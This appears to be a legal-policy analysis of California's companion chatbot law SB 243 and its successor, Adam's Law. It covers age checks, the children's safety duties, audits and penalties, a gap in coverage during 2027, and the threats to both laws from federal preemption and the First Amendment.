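An operator that determines ages must first use the AB 1043 signal, which places a user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that when the signal cannot establish a user's age, notably when someone uses a chatbot through a web browser, the operator must follow California's 2024 social media law. That law's test is whether the operator has "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The Attorney General's draft regulations would accept facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proofs that reveal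 only whether someone is a minor, but not a user's own statement. The final version is due by the end of 2026 and may determine whether OpenAI can rely on its age-prediction system.

If an operator protected all users as children, adults would get the same restrictions, including a limit of two hours a day. The operator could lift the default limits only once it had actual knowledge that a user was not a child, so adults who wanted unrestricted access would still have to establish their age.

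Operators can also exclude children. Those that do must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how they do it, but almost none of the other new duties apply to them. A buyer of Character.AI that kept the ban on open-ended chat for minors might qualify, but only if it kept minors away from every feature that counts as a companion chatbot.

Businesses opposed the bill's age checks less than other parts of it. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the use of AB 1043 signals because companies would not have to build a second system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's criticism in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) concerns AB 1709, a social media law that Newsom signed the same day, not Adam's Law.

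The age checks are still open to reasonable objections. Some adults will have to submit a face scan or an ID to keep using a chatbot in a browser, which reduces their privacy and may deter them from asking about sensitive subjects. The device signal depends on the age entered when someone set up the account, so a teenager who entered a false birth date could appear to be an adult, even though the law would reject a self-declared age in a browser.

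### What operators must do for children

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the chatbot's risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must also explain how it tested for these harms and, if it used only public benchmarks, why it ran no other tests. A chatbot already on the market appears to need no assessment until its next substantial modification, but most companies update their models often.

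The crisis rules go further than SB 243's general duty to refer users to a hotline. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent (unless that would endanger the child), connect the child directly to a crisis line such as 988, or do both. The law therefore lets operators choose the crisis line instead of alerting parents at this stage, although Lecher reported that they will have to alert parents. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and, where practicable, notify a parent.

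By default, an operator must:

- limit each continuous session to one hour;
- limit total chatting time to two hours a day across all of its companion chatbots;
- turn off push notifications;
- turn off persistent memory, meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so they are fixed for a child who has no linked parent. If ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, as the wording of the definition suggests, a 17-year-old's homework sessions would count toward the two hours.

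The memory rule has exceptions. An operator may retain information needed for the child's safety or for preferences such as educational settings. The text on 16- and 17-year-olds is awkwardly drafted, but it appears to let an operator leave memory on by default if the operator has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. These include encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. The list also includes "excessive praise or flattery", which replaced an earlier ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses that industry groups had called vague. A separate section prohibits operators from selling children's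 chat data or using what a child says about themselves to target ads, but operators may still show ads based on products the child shows interest in during a session.

### Audits, penalties and lawsuits

Operators must commission an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and every two years after that. They must send the Attorney General a summary and publish a shorter one. The full report stays confidential, though the Attorney General can obtain it for cause. The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, became law. According to Ramos, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The second version should therefore apply. It leaves rules on auditors' independence and qualifications to other laws.

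Operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption spares startups a large expense, but it also covers many of the specialized companion apps that prompted the legislation. Character.AI, whose business sold at auction for about $32 million, would probably be one of them.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. They do not need to prove that any child was harmed. If an operator failed to apply the daily time limit to 10,000 children, and a court treated that as one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $50 million if the failure was negligent and $150 million if it was intentional.

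Families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and barred behaviors, but not those on risk assessments, audits, advertising or data.

| | SB 243 today | After Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice if a reasonable person would be misled | All users | Unchanged |
| Crisis protocol and referral | All users | Unchanged, with extra duties toward children |
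| Suitability warning and annual reports | Required | Unchanged |
| AI disclosure to minors | Known minors | Deleted; periodic notices to children instead |
| Break reminder every three hours | Known minors | Deleted; usage reminders and time limits instead |
| Sexual material and minors | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | Deleted; reasonable measures against obscene matter, sexual abuse material and romantic interest |
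| What a child must prove to sue | Injury in fact | Actual harm; above $1,000 if financial, serious distress if emotional |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages |

The last two rows apply to claims under the new duties. Adam's Law keeps the right to sue under SB 243 for breaches of the duties that remain in it. A child injured because an operator had no working crisis referral could still claim at least $1,000 under SB 243 and add a claim under Adam's Law.

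### What companies and advocates wanted

In a letter dated August 28, OpenAI (2026) supported the bill, endorsing its age checks, audits and parental controls. It cited ChatGPT for Teens, launched ten days earlier, as evidence that it already applied similar protections automatically. Its main reservation was about the memory rule. O'Leary (2026) argued in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that context from earlier conversations helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns and support longer learning projects. The rule's exceptions largely address that argument.

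The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the March version unless legislators amended it. It objected that no one could reliably predict severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much in age and resilience. It also warned that there were too few qualified auditors, and that prosecutors could win punitive damages without proving harm. Legislators kept the reasonable-child standard, but they dropped the punitive damages, required audits every two years instead of every year, and tied the privacy and discrimination harms to existing law, as the Chamber had asked.

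TechNet argued that it was too soon to legislate again because there was no evidence yet on whether SB 243 was working. That was a fair point, since the law's first annual reports are not due until July 2027, although those reports will contain little that could show whether it works. TechNet also complained that the new bill duplicated SB 243's rules and revived the audits that legislators had removed from SB 243. It said fixed time limits made little sense for general-purpose assistants, but the limits remained in the bill.

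Some children's advocates thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted it to adopt parts of a New York bill modeled on AB 1064. The teachers' union CFT asked for a ban on chatbots simulating emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The final law bars chatbots from showing romantic interest in a child or claiming a special relationship with the child, but it allows them to act as a friend. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults too. The law requires this only of operators that choose not to determine users' ages.

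### A six-month gap in 2027

The new rules start on different dates:

- **January 1, 2027:** SB 243's three duties toward known minors end. The duty to determine ages or protect everyone begins.
- **July 1, 2027:** Risk assessments, the children's crisis rules, default settings, barred behaviors and limits on advertising and data use begin.
- **January 1, 2028:** The Attorney General must have a public complaints system, and operators must have tested their safety controls with children and parents.
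- **January 1, 2029:** The first audits are due for large operators' existing chatbots.
- **January 1, 2032:** The audit exemption for smaller operators ends.

From January through June 2027, neither law will require operators to remind minors to take breaks, tell them they are talking to AI when that is already obvious, or take measures against sexually explicit material. The requirements for a general AI notice, a crisis protocol and a suitability warning will still apply. The option to protect everyone will have little effect during those months, because the protections it refers to will not yet be in force.

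This reading follows from the text, which delays the sections containing the replacement duties but not the section that deletes the old ones. The mismatch was probably an oversight. The version that the Assembly's privacy committee analyzed in July left SB 243's duties in place, and the committee suggested aligning the two laws after TechNet complained of overlap. Legislators then added the deletion without a matching start date.

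No legislator or lawyer appears to have addressed the gap publicly. *A Victory for Children*, which Senator Steve Padilla's office issued when the bill passed, does not mention it. Eichen and Leong give both the January and July dates but describe the old duties simply as replaced. The legislature could fix the problem with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

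The change may have little effect at OpenAI, which has little reason to remove protections that it would have to restore in July. Smaller companion apps have made fewer public commitments and may be more tempted to remove them. The deletion could also complicate lawsuits over conduct in 2026, because the act has no clause expressly preserving claims under the old duties. A family that sues in 2027 over reminders its child never received in 2026 may have to argue that its claim survived the repeal.

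## Could federal action against state AI laws override SB 243?

Congress could override SB 243 but had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws cannot cancel SB 243 on its own. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 243 or Adam's Law, and neither law is known to be on any federal list of targets. A First Amendment lawsuit by the technology industry is probably a more immediate threat to both laws, especially Adam's Law, than anything the administration has done.

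### How a state law can lose its force

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so it does not displace a state law unless Congress has given the president the power to do that. SB 243 could lose its force in three ways:

- Congress could pass a law that bars states from regulating companion chatbots, or that conflicts with SB 243.
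- A court could rule that SB 243 violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.
- A federal agency could issue a rule that preempts (displaces) SB 243, but only within the authority Congress has given that agency.

Losing a federal grant because of its AI law could also put pressure on a state, but the law would remain in place unless the state's legislature repealed it.

### The December 2025 order

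Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticizes a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination but does not mention California or chatbots. It assigned five main tasks:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's "minimally burdensome" national policy.
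- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs or that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of that list.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
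- Two White House advisers had to draft legislation preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order.

Only the last task has an exception for child safety, which bars the advisers from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety protections but does not bind Congress. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list and funding contain no such limit, so the Justice Department could sue over SB 243 even if it agreed that the law protects children. The order's statement that a national framework should protect children would make such a lawsuit awkward but does not forbid it.

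The order told Commerce to deny states with listed laws part of their money from a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. It also told other agencies to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that either don't pass conflicting AI laws or agree not to enforce them while receiving the money. Such an agreement would do limited damage to SB 243, which relies mainly on lawsuits by injured users. California could promise that its own lawyers would not sue, but that would probably not stop a family from suing.

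### What the agencies have done

The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, and first went to court over Colorado's AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, and the department joined the suit two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, who describes the case in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), counts this as a win for the task force. But because Colorado had already agreed to the pause, the case is weak evidence of how the department would do against a state that fought back.

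The order's interstate commerce argument would also be hard to use against SB 243. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were elsewhere. SB 243 likewise applies to chatbots that companies offer to users in California.

Commerce missed its March deadline and, according to WLF, had still not published its list by June 22. There is no sign that it has done so since. Without the list, the broadband penalty has no states to apply to and the FCC's deadline does not start to run. SB 243 was not among the expected targets. In March, S&P Global reported predictions that focused on Colorado's AI Act, Illinois's biometric privacy law and New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of large AI models.

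If Commerce publishes a list, it could argue that SB 243 belongs on it because the law compels companies to show notices, publish their crisis protocols and file annual reports. An FCC disclosure standard might conflict with the same duties. But the FCC's power over AI is doubtful, and courts have stopped it from overriding states before. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 appeals court decision that overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband networks.

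The FTC acted late, proposing a policy statement on July 1 under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it intentionally steers a model's outputs away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with state law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the statement is guidance, not a rule. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's law as its example of a state law that federal law could implicitly preempt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) replied that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The privacy group EPIC (2026) added that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive.

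The FTC's theory applies poorly to SB 243 in any case. A notice that a chatbot is AI corrects a false impression, and a crisis protocol that the operator must publish is unlikely to mislead anyone about how the chatbot behaves.

### Bills in Congress

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the framework, states could still enforce *generally applicable* laws that protect children. This exception is narrower than the one in the executive order, and it might not cover SB 243 because SB 243 applies only to AI.

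According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, the administration was offering by June that if Congress blocked state AI laws, it would back federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns unauthorized digital replicas of people. Neither act is mainly about companion chatbots, so California could lose its chatbot rules without getting federal equivalents.

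A draft called the Great American AI Act would affect SB 243 much less. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to WLF, the draft would stop states from regulating the *development* of AI models for three years. States could still enforce general laws and laws on how companies offer and deploy AI products. SB 243's duties fall on companies that make a chatbot available to users, so the draft should leave them in force. Adam's Law is at greater risk because it requires operators to assess and test a chatbot before release. A company that builds its own model might argue that this requirement regulates development, though it applies to the chatbot and not to the underlying model.

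Other proposals are harder to assess:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions. SB 243 would be safe wherever a company could comply with both laws and the state rule did not obstruct the federal one.
- The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have a federal AI center help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues that this could let agencies occupy the whole field and implicitly preempt state laws. That seems a stretch, because voluntary advice rarely displaces a binding state law.
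- A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It is unclear whether the draft spares child-safety laws.
- Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own in Congress. It is unclear how the draft would treat chatbot laws. By June the company had argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in the states' favor, according to WLF.

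Federal chatbot bills raise a different problem because they cover the same subject as SB 243. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. A company could obey it by excluding minors and still give adults in California the crisis referrals that SB 243 requires, so the two could largely coexist. A federal chatbot bill that barred states from setting stricter rules would be a much greater threat to SB 243, even if it protected children well.

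The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Would a child-safety exception save SB 243?

If Congress preempted state AI laws but copied the executive order's exception for laws "relating to" child safety protections, SB 243's three duties toward known minors would clearly qualify. The AI notice and the crisis protocol are less certain to qualify because, as ZwillGen points out, they apply to users of all ages.

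California would argue that the whole act relates to child safety, because Padilla wrote it in response to a 14-year-old's death and its crisis protocol protects teenagers as well as adults. An opponent would reply that an exception for child safety should not preserve rules for adults' conversations. A court could accept both arguments and let California enforce the notice and protocol for minors only. Operators would then need to identify which users are minors to know when the state duties applied.

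Adam's Law makes this problem worse for SB 243. On January 1, 2027, it deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors, the parts that fit the exception best. SB 243 will then consist mostly of protections for everyone, apart from its warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The new child-safety duties would clearly fall within the exception.

If federal law displaced only part of SB 243, the rest could survive under the doctrine of severability, which lets a court remove the invalid part of a statute and enforce the remainder. California courts ask whether the invalid part is grammatically separate, whether the remainder can work without it, and whether the legislature would have passed the remainder alone. SB 243 does well on all three. The AI notice works without the crisis protocol, and the legislature has chosen to keep both while deleting the duties toward minors.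 The annual reports are the exception, because they would have little purpose without the protocol requirement.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. It probably offers chatbot operators little defense against SB 243, because a chatbot's replies come from the operator's own system rather than from another user. Character.AI would have a somewhat better argument, since its users write the characters' descriptions, but the model still writes the replies. An operator that fails to show an AI notice is also responsible for that omission, regardless of who wrote the chat.

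The First Amendment is a more serious problem. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that Padilla himself raised possible constitutional problems while SB 243 was in committee. Companies could argue that the state cannot force them to speak. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* explains that a challenge to the required disclosures would depend on whether they are "purely factual" and "uncontroversial", serve a legitimate state interest and avoid undue burdens.

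The statement that a chatbot is AI should pass that test easily. The suitability warning is more vulnerable, because whether companion chatbots are unsuitable for some minors is partly a matter of opinion. Similar warnings on social media are already being challenged in court. Bilyk (2026), in *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*, reported a challenge to California's version, AB 56, in October. In November the trade group NetChoice sued over New York's, arguing that it compels companies "to speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A court had already blocked a similar law in Colorado. If California loses the AB 56 case, SB 243's suitability warning would be an obvious one to challenge next.

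The other line of attack, against rules on what a chatbot may say, depends on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, which is unsettled. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. If higher courts decide that it is, Adam's Law will be much harder to defend than SB 243. California would have to show that the content-based rules in Adam's Law, such as the one against "excessive praise or flattery", are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing child suicide is clearly a compelling interest, but a limit on flattery is only loosely connected to it.

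The age checks in Adam's Law could also face a challenge. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on pornographic websites. California could cite that decision, but most chatbot conversations don't involve pornography, and adults have a right to them.

No known suit challenges SB 243 or Adam's Law on these grounds. In January 2026, though, xAI asked a federal court to block AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, partly on First Amendment grounds, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Justice Department could join a private suit against Adam's Law, as it did in Colorado.

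### One national standard or many state laws

Trump argues in his order that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. The volume of legislation supports the first point. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures cited by S&P Global. State regulation expanded again in 2026, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association.

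Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not produced a national standard to replace them. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* presents the state laws as a starting point for federal legislation. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that state lawmakers had retreated from broad AI bills and were passing narrower ones on subjects such as children's use of chatbots.

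The states' argument is stronger in the case of SB 243. Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* describes clear AI disclosures as a common feature of state companion chatbot laws, and a company can usually meet several such rules with one notice. Differences in scope, such as the one between New York's definition and California's, are a nuisance, but a company can apply the broader definition everywhere.

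The case for a national standard is stronger against Adam's Law. Its two-hour daily limit, default ban on persistent memory and independent audit require more than adding a notice. If other states choose different limits, a company will have to build different versions of its product or apply the strictest rules to children nationwide.
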